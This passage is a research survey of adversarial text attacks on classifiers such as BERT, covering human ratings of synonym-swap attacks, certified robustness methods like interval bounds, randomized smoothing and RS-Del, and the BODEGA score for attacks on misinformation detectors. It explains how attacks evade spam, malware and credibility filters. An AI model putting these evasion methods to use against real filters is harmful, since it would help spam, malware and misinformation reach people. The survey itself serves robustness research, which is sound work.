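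Morris and colleagues also report in their abstract that 38% of the changes introduce grammatical errors. This figure comes from the grammar checker and does not measure changes in meaning. It matches the average across the five data sets, where the share of altered texts with new errors ranged from 20.1% to 61.2%. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) cites the 38% as the share of changes that altered the meaning. Morris and colleagues give average ratings for meaning, but no such percentage.

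### Ratings of single swaps

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues had workers judge word swaps one at a time. For each of four attacks, workers saw 100 swaps in fragments of about eleven words, with the changed word highlighted. They rated how much they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 stands for "somewhat agree".

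| Attack | Source of new words | Minimum sentence similarity | Average rating | Swaps rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted word vectors | 0.878 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | none | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions | 0.2 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | 0.936 | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE had the strictest limit on sentence similarity and the lowest ratings. A variant of it also had the highest similarity score in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' comparison of four attacks. Both BAE and BERT-Attack use BERT to find words that could fill a given position. For "wonderful" in "a wonderful film", these might well include "terrible", which fits the sentence but reverses its meaning.

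An attack usually makes several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues called it valid only if every one of them passes. If a share $q$ of swaps pass, and a share $p(i)$ of attacks make $i$ swaps, the estimated share of valid attacks is

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so an attack has a 24% chance of being valid with one swap, 6% with two, and just over 1% with three. Averaged over the actual numbers of swaps, the chance is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues therefore state that between 96% and 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

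That range is much less certain than the ratings behind it because nobody rated a whole altered text. Hauser and colleagues consider their estimate generous, since readers who see several odd words are likely to be stricter. But the formula assumes that good swaps are spread evenly across texts. If $q$ is instead 0.48 in half the texts and 0 in the other half, the average is still 0.24, but 12% of attacks with two swaps are valid instead of 6%. A text with one weak synonym may also still be valid if its other words are unchanged.

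Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, reached a similar conclusion without human raters. They used WordNet to classify 26,600 swaps that PWWS had made in news texts. Only about 20% of the new words were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text, while 75% were synonyms in a different sense. For example, WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but only "commend" fits the sense in "I highly recommend it". This may explain why Hauser and colleagues' workers rated PWWS's swaps 3.83 on average when they saw only the two words and 2.70 when they saw the context.

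Chiang and Lee also examined the 30 nearest neighbours of each swapped word in the counter-fitted vectors. On average, 0.22 were synonyms of the word in its intended sense, 1.01 were synonyms of it in another sense, and 27.22 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. WordNet is a strict standard, since it would not count a more general term, such as "motor vehicle" for "car", as a synonym. A program also estimated the intended sense of each word, possibly with errors. Even so, far fewer of the neighbours were synonyms than the term "synonym attack" suggests.

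### Kept label, kept meaning and kept purpose

Jin and colleagues also asked their judges to label a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences. The two versions received the same label for 92% of the film sentences and 85% of the SNLI examples. A reader can recognise a review as negative without being able to tell what it originally criticised, so matching labels do not show that the meaning was preserved.

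Readers' labels can be used to detect one serious failure, where an attack changes the correct label. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out that an attack could count as fooling a sentiment classifier by replacing "amazing" with "awful", even though the classifier would be right about the new text. They tested three attacks on short Yelp reviews, with 50 altered reviews for each attack at each strength. Workers judged whether each altered review was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it sounded and whether it was positive or negative. Only TextFooler produced acceptable paraphrases. Xu and colleagues concluded that all three attacks tended to preserve the original sentiment less well as their success rate rose. But for two of them, readers recognised the original sentiment more often at the higher strength, so the evidence for this trade-off is mixed.

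Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured label and meaning separately on a larger scale. Their 378 participants assessed more than 3,000 short reviews of films and businesses, both originals and texts altered by nine attacks. They rated how well the altered version preserved the original's meaning, from 1 (not preserved) to 4 (preserved). The table covers six of the nine attacks.

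| Attack | Readers chose the original label | Average rating for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Kuleshov and colleagues' greedy attack | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |

Participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of unaltered reviews, so the first three attacks hardly changed how readers classified the text. But none of the three had a meaning rating close to 4. The greedy attack and PWWS had the same meaning rating, though participants gave the expected label at quite different rates for the two.

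Across all nine attacks, readers gave 28.1% of the altered reviews a different label. They also did this for 11.2% of the originals, so the attacks probably account for about 17 percentage points. Changing more words had no detectable effect on the label, but it lowered the ratings for meaning. A low modification rate is therefore some evidence that a text kept its meaning, but not that it kept its label.

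An edit can also change the correct label without changing the meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing "why" to "wherefore" in a text given to a classifier that separates modern English from Shakespeare's.

Neither of these may matter to an attacker as long as the text still serves its purpose. For example, a spam message might read "You have won 900 dollars. Reply today to claim it."

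| Change | Still spam | Same meaning | Likely to get replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reply" becomes "Answer" | yes | yes | yes |
| "900" becomes "700" | yes | no | yes |
| obscure synonyms for most words | yes | roughly | doubtful |
| second sentence deleted | yes | no | no |

By this standard, an attack with a low rating for meaning can still be harmful. The second change gives the recipient false information about a prize that never existed.

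Dyrmishi and colleagues agree that the right test depends on the attacker's situation, but they argue that attackers often need to do more than preserve a text's label. Spam, phishing and fake news still have to convince a person after passing the filter. In their survey, readers suspected a computer of having altered 60.3% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. These readers knew that some texts had been altered, so an ordinary recipient might be less suspicious. Suspicion may also not matter. Morris and colleagues, for instance, mention people who download pirated PDF files, know the files have been changed, and don't mind as long as the content is intact.

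None of these studies directly tested the argument about purpose. They used reviews, news and sentence pairs, and didn't measure whether a reader would have answered, clicked or paid. Ke and colleagues' 2016 participants did rewrite real spam, but nobody had to respond to it. The argument is a good reason to doubt that poor ratings make an attack useless, but there is little evidence of how often a changed message still serves its purpose.

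### One text or two

Readers who see only the altered text can judge whether it is clear, natural or positive, but they need to compare it with the original to tell whether its meaning has changed. For example, they can't otherwise notice that 900 dollars has become 700.

*Vision-fused Attack* (2024) used human readers to rank six attacks on translation systems in two stages, and the ranking changed between them. In the first stage, 105 people knew that each text contained changes and said whether these affected their understanding. In the second, they compared the originals with the texts that had passed the first stage. An earlier attack, DRTT, did best in the first stage, but the paper's own attack overtook it in the second. DRTT's replacements were grammatically similar to the original words, so the sentences read well but often meant something else. The study used only 20 altered texts,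 so the ranking is uncertain.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found a similar reversal for grammar. When readers saw altered texts alone, they reported errors least often for BERT-Attack (23.7%) and most often for CLARE (53.8%), another attack that uses a language model's predictions. When the same readers later compared other altered texts with their originals, they reported new errors most often for BERT-Attack (55.4%) and least often for CLARE (16.4%). The readers saw different texts and answered different questions in the two tasks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

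Which of the two designs to use depends on how the result will be used. A spam recipient never sees the original, so ratings of the altered text alone better reflect the attacker's problem. To test a claim that an attack preserves meaning, raters need to see both the original and the altered text.

### Which scores agree with readers

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, compared automatic measures with human ratings for machine translation. They proposed a scale with six levels:

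- 0: the meaning is completely different, or one sentence is meaningless;
- 1: the topic is the same but the meaning differs;
- 2: some key information differs;
- 3: the key information is the same but details differ;
- 4: the meaning is essentially the same, but some wording is unnatural;
- 5: the meaning is essentially the same, and both sentences are well formed.

Changing "win" to "w1n" would probably get a 4. Changing $900 to $700 would get a 2 or a 3, depending on whether the reader considers the amount key information.

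Two people rated each pair of sentences, and when they disagreed, a third person decided. Each of the 900 French pairs consisted of an original input and a version with one to three words changed. Each of the 1,200 English pairs consisted of two translations. Michel and colleagues then calculated how well three measures correlated with the ratings. BLEU counts shared sequences of words, METEOR also recognises synonyms and related word forms, and chrF counts shared sequences of characters.

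| Sentences | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French inputs | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF, which compares only characters, agreed best with human ratings, though its lead over METEOR in English was not statistically significant. Some of its advantage in French may come from the choice of attacks, since a third of the pairs contained words with swapped letters, which word-based measures treat as new words. Even with a correlation of 0.586, a straight-line fit on chrF would explain only about a third of the variation in the ratings.

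Michel and colleagues also proposed comparing the damage to the input with the damage to the output. They add the input's similarity to the original, from 0 to 1, to the proportional loss in translation quality, and call the attack successful if the sum exceeds 1. For one French-to-English system, swapping letters gave $0.87 + 0.24 = 1.11$. Replacing words with their nearest neighbours gave $0.78 + 0.15 = 0.93$, which means it damaged the input more than the translation.

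Some evidence from human readers supports sentence encoders, despite the criticism of them. Xu and colleagues found that encoder scores broadly matched their workers' judgements of paraphrases, while BLEU gave high scores to an attack whose paraphrases were poor. Hauser and colleagues found that swaps with higher encoder scores were more likely to satisfy readers. An encoder can therefore help separate bad attacks from better ones on average.

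Similarity scores do much worse when the meaning depends on one word. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news texts and measured the similarity of the surrounding passage with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or more, and many attacks set their acceptance threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The altered passage shares most of its words with the original, and most encoders are not trained to tell such sentences apart.

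Counter-fitted word vectors handle antonyms better. Chiang and Lee measured how well the vectors' cosine similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.980 against antonyms but 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, because forms such as "film" and "films" tend to have closer vectors than true synonyms do. A stricter similarity threshold therefore favours changes of ending, which are often ungrammatical. The grammar checker in Morris and colleagues' stricter attack misses many of these errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported an average of 0.97 errors.

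### Studies since 2024

High scores and poor human ratings still occur together. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports automatic scores of 0.68 to 0.86 for texts from a 2024 shared task, but people found that only 11% of these texts had kept their meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that 7% of another team's texts had kept theirs.

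Training a model to evade a classifier can make its paraphrases worse. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a small test on financial sentences. Readers gave the original label to all of an ordinary paraphrasing model's output, but to only 59% after it was trained to fool the classifier. The figure for the strongest competing attack was 50%. However, the trained model fooled the classifier about eight times as often as the ordinary one. If the small sample is representative, it still produced nearly five times as many evasions that kept the original label.

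Papers still give raters inconsistent instructions. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) told annotators to count partly equivalent sentences as having the same meaning. One of its examples pairs the news that Rhode Island had passed a marriage equality law with congratulations to the state on being the tenth to do so. Morris and colleagues' workers might well have objected to the added number. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), two annotators instead chose which of two altered texts better preserved the original's meaning. This method can rank attacks, but even the preferred text may not preserve the meaning. Panels can also be small, such as the four native speakers who judged the 150 examples in *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024).

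Alkaeed and colleagues replaced similarity with entailment, which means that one text must be true if the other is. They required entailment in both directions, which rules out changing "kid" to "girl", since not every kid is a girl. The test is also meant to catch the difference between a patient who "has chest pain" and one who "denies chest pain", which a similarity score can miss.

In one study, a language model rewrote 200 medical questions in ten ways each, and the researchers kept the 1,776 versions that at least two of three entailment models accepted. A clinician accepted 1,761 of these, or 99%. That is far better than any result for the attacks above, but the task was easier, because the language model was told to preserve every clinical fact and the rewrites weren't designed to fool anything. The clinician also didn't review the 224 versions that the entailment models rejected,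 so the study doesn't show how many good rewrites the filter discards. An attacker would search through many unnatural variants for one that passes, and Chiang and Lee warn that filters need separate testing on such text.

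## Robustness guarantees and the distance they assume, 2019 to 2026

A classifier can be much less robust than a failed attack suggests. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier of film-review sentences trained on examples from an attack called HotFlip. When HotFlip could make at most three keyboard typos per sentence, the classifier still labelled 74.9% of the sentences correctly. A check of every permitted combination of typos showed that it labelled only 25.8% of the sentences correctly in all cases.

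A robustness certificate avoids this error, but only within its stated distance, so a certificate against three typos does not cover replacing a word with a synonym. Checking every text is practical only for very small distances. The worst sentence in this test had 206 texts to check with one typo, 21,116 with two and 1,436,026 with three. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to bound the classifier's output on all the permitted texts at once.

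### Interval bounds over synonym lists

A ten-word message has $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ versions if each word can be kept or replaced with one of four others. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace any or all of the words in a film review, each with a neighbour from that word's list. The median review had $10^{31}$ versions. They based the lists on Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, but fixed each list in advance from the original text.

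Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces each list of words with a range for every number in the word vector. It then calculates the lowest and highest values that each layer of the network could produce from those ranges. Suppose a filter gives each word two numbers, scores the word by subtracting the second from the first, and blocks messages with a total score above 0. Let "money" be $(3, 1)$ and "cash" be $(2, 0)$, so that each scores 2. The first number ranges from 2 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, so the lowest score in these ranges is $2 - 1 = 1$. If the other words in the message add up to $-0.5$, the total is at least 0.5, and the filter provably blocks both versions. If they add up to $-1.5$, the filter still blocks both versions, with a score of 0.5, but the proof fails because the ranges include $(2, 1)$, which belongs to neither word and lowers the bound to $-0.5$.

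Such losses build up from layer to layer, so Jia and colleagues trained their networks to keep the bounds tight. The table shows the accuracy of one type of network on film reviews.

| Training | Unmodified reviews | Under the genetic attack | Certified for all swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| with interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The second network's true accuracy under the worst swaps must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, because the certificate gives a lower limit and the attack an upper one. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours. The main drawback was the eight-point loss of accuracy on unmodified reviews.

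Huang, Stanforth and colleagues limited the number of swaps rather than allowing all of them at once. For each text with a single swap, they multiplied its difference from the original by the limit, say three. A text with three swaps is the average of three of these stretched points, so the region between the points contains every text with up to three swaps. In the typo experiment, a network trained with these bounds classified 73.1% of the sentences correctly under every permitted change, compared with 10.3% for a network trained the ordinary way. On unmodified sentences, its accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% for the ordinary network.

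Counter-fitted vectors increased the number of sentences certified in their synonym experiments, because these vectors place synonyms closer together and so make the region to check smaller. But Chiang and Lee found that few neighbours in these vectors are true synonyms, so a guarantee based on them can cover many swaps that no careful attacker would make and miss suitable swaps that are not on the list of neighbours.

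### One code for each group of synonyms

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes an encoder that gives all the words in a cluster of synonyms the same code before the text reaches the network, much as Li and Vorobeychik's equivalence-based classification merges features. Swaps within a cluster therefore don't change the network's input, so there is no need to bound their effect.

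A word's neighbours are up to ten of the nearest words within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted vectors. The encoder goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the rarest. If a word has no code, the encoder gives it the code of its closest neighbour that has one, or uses the word itself as the code if there is no such neighbour. The encoder then gives the same code to any of the word's neighbours that still lack one.

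When words form chains of neighbours, the clusters depend on the order in which the encoder processes the words. Suppose "good", "decent", "passable" and "mediocre" form a chain in which only adjacent words are neighbours. If the encoder processes "good" first and "mediocre" second, it creates two clusters, and swapping "decent" for "passable" still changes the network's input. If it processes "passable" second, all four words share a code, so the network receives the same input for "good" as for "mediocre". When Jia and colleagues merged every chain completely, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single class, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

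The table shows how Wang and colleagues' encoder compared with interval bounds on film reviews, using the same type of network.

| Training | Unmodified | Greedy attack | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 88.7% | 13.3% | 4.4% | 7.1% |
| interval bounds | 78.6% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 71.5% |
| synonym encoding | 86.8% | 66.4% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

Encoding reduced accuracy on unmodified reviews much less and was about as robust against two of the three attacks. It also worked with BERT, which the researchers considered too large for interval bounds. BERT's accuracy was 89.5% without an attack and 89.3% under each of the three attacks. The larger drops in the table mean that the attacks found swaps between words with different codes, which the guarantee does not cover.

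Wang and colleagues also considered whether a shared code erases useful distinctions. They replaced 10% of the words in news articles with random dictionary words and concluded that the concern was minor, because an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. But the topic of a news article usually shows in many of its words, so losing a few at random does little harm. A review's sentiment can depend on one word, and they did not test what happens when that word shares a code with its opposite.

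### Votes among altered copies

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) proves guarantees that hold for any changes to a limited number of features. It uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common label. Each binary feature in a copy keeps its original value with probability $\alpha$ and flips otherwise.

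The size of the majority determines the radius. Suppose $\alpha = 0.8$, and the classifier labels 90% of a spam message's copies malicious. The attacker now flips one feature of the message. Before the flip, 80% of the copies had the feature's original value and 20% had the other value. Afterwards, the proportions are reversed. The worst case for the defender is that the malicious votes came mainly from copies with the original value: all of the 80%, plus half of the 20%. After the flip, the malicious share is

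$$1 \cdot 0.2 + 0.5 \cdot 0.8 = 0.6.$$

This is still a majority, so changing a single feature cannot get the message through. If the attacker flips two features, the worst-case share is 0.30, so the certified Hamming radius is 1. A radius of 1 requires a share above 87.5%, and a radius of 2 requires one above about 96.9%.

The calculation uses only the classifier's votes, so it applies to many classifiers but tends to understate their robustness. On black-and-white images of handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues certified 92.1% of the images against one changed pixel, 77.4% against two and 9.7% against seven. Checking every possible change showed that the true figures for one and two pixels were 95.4% and 92.6%. The votes are also estimated from a sample, here 100,000 copies per image, so each certificate holds with high confidence but not certainty.

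For text, a common variant hides words instead of flipping features. Suppose the method hides each word with probability 0.9. Two texts that differ in $r$ words produce identical copies whenever it hides all $r$ of them, which happens with probability $0.9^r$. The vote can therefore differ between the texts by at most $1 - 0.9^r$. If the original label has 95% of the votes, it keeps at least

$$0.95 - (1 - 0.9^r),$$

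which is 54% for five changed words and 48% for six. The radius is 5.

This calculation does not depend on which words the attacker changes or what replaces them. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) notes that for the usual ways of smoothing text, the worst case depends only on how many words the attacker may change. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for certifying large language models, also defines its radius as the number of changed words. These certificates protect against unlisted synonyms, but they count an antonym as the same size of change as a synonym.

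### Random deletion and edit distance

Hidden words keep their places, so the masking argument applies only to texts of equal length. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, deleted elements from the copies instead, which lets inputs of different lengths produce the same copy. They applied the method to Windows programs, which their classifier reads as a sequence of bytes. If the method deletes each byte with probability $p$ and the winning label has a share $\mu$ of the votes, then after $r$ insertions, deletions or replacements its share is at least

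$$\mu - 1 + p^r.$$

With $\mu = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, the calculation is the same as for hidden words, and the radius is again 5, now measured in edits. An attacker who can only insert bytes is slightly weaker. The method deletes all $r$ inserted bytes with probability $0.9^r$, leaving a copy of the original file, so the share is at least $0.95 \cdot 0.9^r$ and the radius is 6.

The formula also requires $p^r$ to stay above one half even when every copy receives the same label, so the deletion rate alone determines the largest possible radius. The median radii on one of the paper's two collections of programs are very close to this maximum.

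| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Ceiling from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The radius is therefore mostly the designers' choice, and they can raise it until the classifier can no longer classify what is left of the file correctly. Without smoothing, accuracy was 98.9%.

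RS-Del classified 91% of the programs correctly with a certificate of at least 128 bytes. For a file of 10 kilobytes, that radius covers more than $10^{606}$ other files. In the paper's test of a widely used set of hand-written detection rules, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could probably break most of the matches within this distance. But 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of the median program's size. An attacker who pads a file with harmless code quickly exceeds the certified radius, and four of the six published attacks tested in the paper went far beyond it. In these tests, smoothing still lowered the success rate of most of the attacks, but it isn't guaranteed to do so outside the radius.

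*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to text, where length varies a great deal. Deleting most of the words leaves a long email recognisable, but not a short one. The deletion rate therefore rises with the length $n$, roughly as $1 - k/n$, so each copy keeps about $k$ words. If $k$ is 20, the rate is 80% for a text of 100 words and 98% for one of 1,000. At fixed rates of 80% and 98%, the ceilings would be 3 and 34 edits. AdaptDel's exact calculation is more complicated because an attacker who inserts words also changes the deletion rate.

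On four data sets, including the SpamAssassin emails, AdaptDel and a tuned version of it increased the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods, with little or no loss of accuracy. The median number of texts inside the certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of that size corresponds to only four or five more edits, because a single edit to a text of 200 words has about 20 million possible results with a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

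The underlying bound has not changed much since. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) tests an approximation to certificates that takes less computation, and for text it starts from the same formula with a fixed deletion rate. Its edit-distance radii therefore have the same upper limits of 6 at a 90% deletion rate and 68 at 99%.

### Limiting how much one edit can do

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies texts against character edits without random copies. Its method, LipsLev, calculates a Lipschitz constant $G$, which limits how much a single edit can change the gap between the scores of two classes. If the winning class leads by a margin $g$, the certified radius is $g/G$, rounded down. With a margin of 2.4 and a limit of 1, two edits leave a lead of at least 0.4, so the radius is 2.

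To find $G$, the researchers calculate a limit for each layer of the network and multiply the results. Edit distance applies only to strings, but the intermediate layers produce sequences of vectors, so the researchers use a distance that works for both. Deleting or inserting a vector costs its length, and replacing it costs its distance from the new vector. If each character is encoded as a vector with a single one and zeros elsewhere, this distance equals ordinary edit distance under a suitable norm.

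The table shows the best results for two edits on each data set. The third column comes from testing every possible edit.

| Texts | Accuracy | Correct under any single edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Sentences about films | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Film reviews | 69.6% | 61.0% | 28.7% | 6.8% |
| Real and fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

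LipsLev took less than 0.02 seconds per text, while testing every edit took between 2 and 979 seconds. But most of its certificates are small, and the strong result on fake news comes from only 50 texts. The method also restricts the classifier severely. Without the restriction, a network of the same design classified 87.2% of the film sentences correctly, but the calculated limit on the effect of one edit was 129, too high for any certificates. Holding the limit at 1 reduced accuracy to 66.6%. The method does not yet work for transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's language models.

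LipsLev measures its radius in characters and word-based methods measure theirs in words, so a radius of 2 in LipsLev is not on the same scale as a radius of 5 in a word-based method. For this reason, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues compare methods by the number of texts each guarantee covers. That count treats all texts alike, although nearly all of the $10^{606}$ files in the region around a program contain random bytes that no attacker would put there.

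### Four changes to one message

The table shows the radius at which each kind of certificate for "win money now" would include four other messages.

| Certificate | win cash now | win m0ney now | not win money now | claim your cash prize today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym list or shared code | included if "cash" is listed | never | never | never |
| Changed words (Hamming) | 1 | 1 | never | never |
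| Word edits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Character edits | 5 | 1 | 4 | at least 14 |

A list could also include misspellings, as the keyboard version does, but it would need an entry for each one. The Hamming row compares the texts word by word, not as bags of words.

LipsLev's certificates of one or two edits would include only the misspelling in the table. A radius of one word edit includes three of the four messages, but three words are too few for random deletion. At a deletion rate of 90%, about 73% of the copies would be empty, so the filter would give nearly the same answer whatever the message said. Useful radii require longer texts, but thoroughly paraphrasing a longer text also takes more edits. Rewriting a 200-word email could easily take 100 word edits, far more than five.

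So none of these guarantees is much use against an attacker who rewrites the whole message, which was by far the more effective approach in Josten and Weis's tests on spam. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues said in 2019 that their guarantee did not cover paraphrases. Text-CRS, a 2024 method, certifies texts against reordered words and small changes to word vectors, but according to *AdaptDel*, certificates of that kind typically don't cover even a single edit.

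### The same answer for different meanings

A certificate can also cover edits that should change the label. *RS-Del* gives the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier with a valid certificate of radius 1 for the first sentence must give all three the same label, so it must get at least one wrong.

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and with a large enough radius, so it does not count errors on texts outside the test set. Suppose the test set contains "He likes cat" but not "He hates cat". If the certificate for the first sentence covers the second, the classifier must give both the same label, and this mistake on the second sentence improves the score. Larger radii make such mistakes more likely. Restricting the changes to synonyms, as Jia and colleagues did, avoids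 most of these cases, provided the synonym list contains no words that change the correct label.

The harm depends on how often a single word changes the correct answer. A spam filter can block both "win money now" and "not win money now" without harm, since nobody needs to receive either message.

For programs, the dangerous certificates are those for harmless files. Suppose a harmless program downloads its updates from a 20-byte address. An attacker who replaces that address can make the program install malware. If the original program is certified against changes of up to 128 bytes, the detector must also classify the altered version as harmless.

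RS-Del can reduce this risk by requiring fewer votes for the label "malicious" than for "harmless". The stated reason is that attackers gain little from getting harmless files blocked. With a deletion rate of 99.5%, the lower requirement raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. By the paper's formula, a malicious radius that large limits the certificate of any harmless file to about 11 bytes, which is too short to include the new address.

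## Combined scores and language models as judges, 2023 to 2026

A robustness certificate covers changes under one distance chosen in advance, but a researcher comparing finished attacks can use several measures at once. Edit distance and similarity scores fail on different kinds of change, so a combination might do better than either alone. In 2023, *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* introduced a combined score as part of BODEGA, a set of tests for classifiers that detect unreliable text, such as propaganda and false claims.

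### The BODEGA score

Most earlier evaluations set a minimum similarity and counted how often the attacker succeeded within it. BODEGA does the reverse, because no single threshold suits every kind of text. An altered text must change the classifier's decision, and its score then depends on how similar it is to the original:

$$\text{BODEGA}(x^A, x') = \text{Con} \times \text{Sem} \times \text{Char}.$$

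The confusion score, Con, is 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it does not. The character score, Char, is the length-scaled form of edit distance described earlier, which is 1 for identical texts. The semantic score, Sem, comes from BLEURT, a neural network that compares a sentence with a reference sentence.

BLEURT was designed to evaluate machine translation and other generated text. Its training data included artificial sentence pairs that differed in meaning, some of them contradictory, so an added "not" should affect its score more than it affects a count of changed words. BLEURT gives about 1 to identical sentences and about 0 to unrelated ones, and BODEGA clips scores to that range. For longer texts, BODEGA pairs each sentence with its closest counterpart and averages the scores. Reversing the meaning of one sentence in a 40-sentence article can therefore lower the semantic score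 by only about 0.025.

The table applies the formula to four versions of "win money now", supposing each gets past the filter. The character scores are exact, but the semantic scores are assumed for illustration.

| Modified message | Edit distance | Character score | Semantic score (assumed) | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| win m0ney now | 1 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| win cash now | 5 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
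| not win money now | 4 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| claim your cash prize today | 22 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The paraphrase keeps the offer but scores lower than the message that withdraws it. Even a perfect semantic score would raise its result only to 0.19, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed the smallest of them. The misspelling has a high character score, but if BLEURT gave the message only 0.30 because of the spelling "m0ney", the result would be 0.28.

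Multiplying the two scores therefore gives a high result only when a change is small by both measures. Taking the larger score instead would raise the results for both the paraphrase and the misspelling, but it would also give "not win money now" a score of 0.76.

An attack's overall score is the average over all the texts it tried to alter, with failures counted as 0. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* shows how much the character score can affect a comparison of attacks. Its program, TREPAT, uses a language model to rephrase a text. One version uses the rephrased text unchanged. The other breaks it into separate replacements and applies them step by step until the classifier's decision changes. The table compares both versions with two word-replacement attacks, all against a BERT classifier that detects propaganda in single sentences.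 Each attack could query the classifier at most 50 times per text. The last column is the product of the average confusion and semantic scores, so it only approximates the BODEGA score without the character score.

| Attack | Decisions changed | Semantic score | Character score | BODEGA score | Without character score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 35% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| BeamAttack | 24% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
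| TREPAT, step by step | 39% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| TREPAT, whole rephrasing | 56% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Whole rephrasing has the lowest score when the character score is included and the highest when it is left out, so the ranking depends on whether the evaluator thinks a rewritten sentence should lose points for looking different. Ranking highest doesn't make it the best attack, since its semantic score is also low and some of its rephrasings may well have lost the meaning.

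Two linguists also compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best competing attack, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they thought TREPAT preserved the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. They agreed with each other 75% of the time.

Some direct evidence links very high BODEGA scores to preserved meaning. For the 2023 paper, researchers examined the 20 highest-scoring texts from one attack in each of four tasks, and judged that 82.5% had kept the original's meaning well enough. They found serious changes of meaning in none of the propaganda sentences, one news article, five fact-checking texts and eight rumour discussions. They accepted larger changes if these affected only a few unimportant sentences of a long text. Because they examined only the highest-scoring texts from one attack, their results provide little evidence about what a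 middling score means.

### Six teams and two rankings

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6 on Robustness of Credibility* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which six teams attacked classifiers in five domains: biased news, propaganda, false claims, rumours and COVID-19 misinformation. The three classifiers in each domain were a small LSTM network, BERT, and a RoBERTa model whose training included texts altered by BERT-Attack. The organisers revealed the RoBERTa model only a week before the deadline. The official ranking was based on the average BODEGA score over all 15 combinations of domain and classifier.

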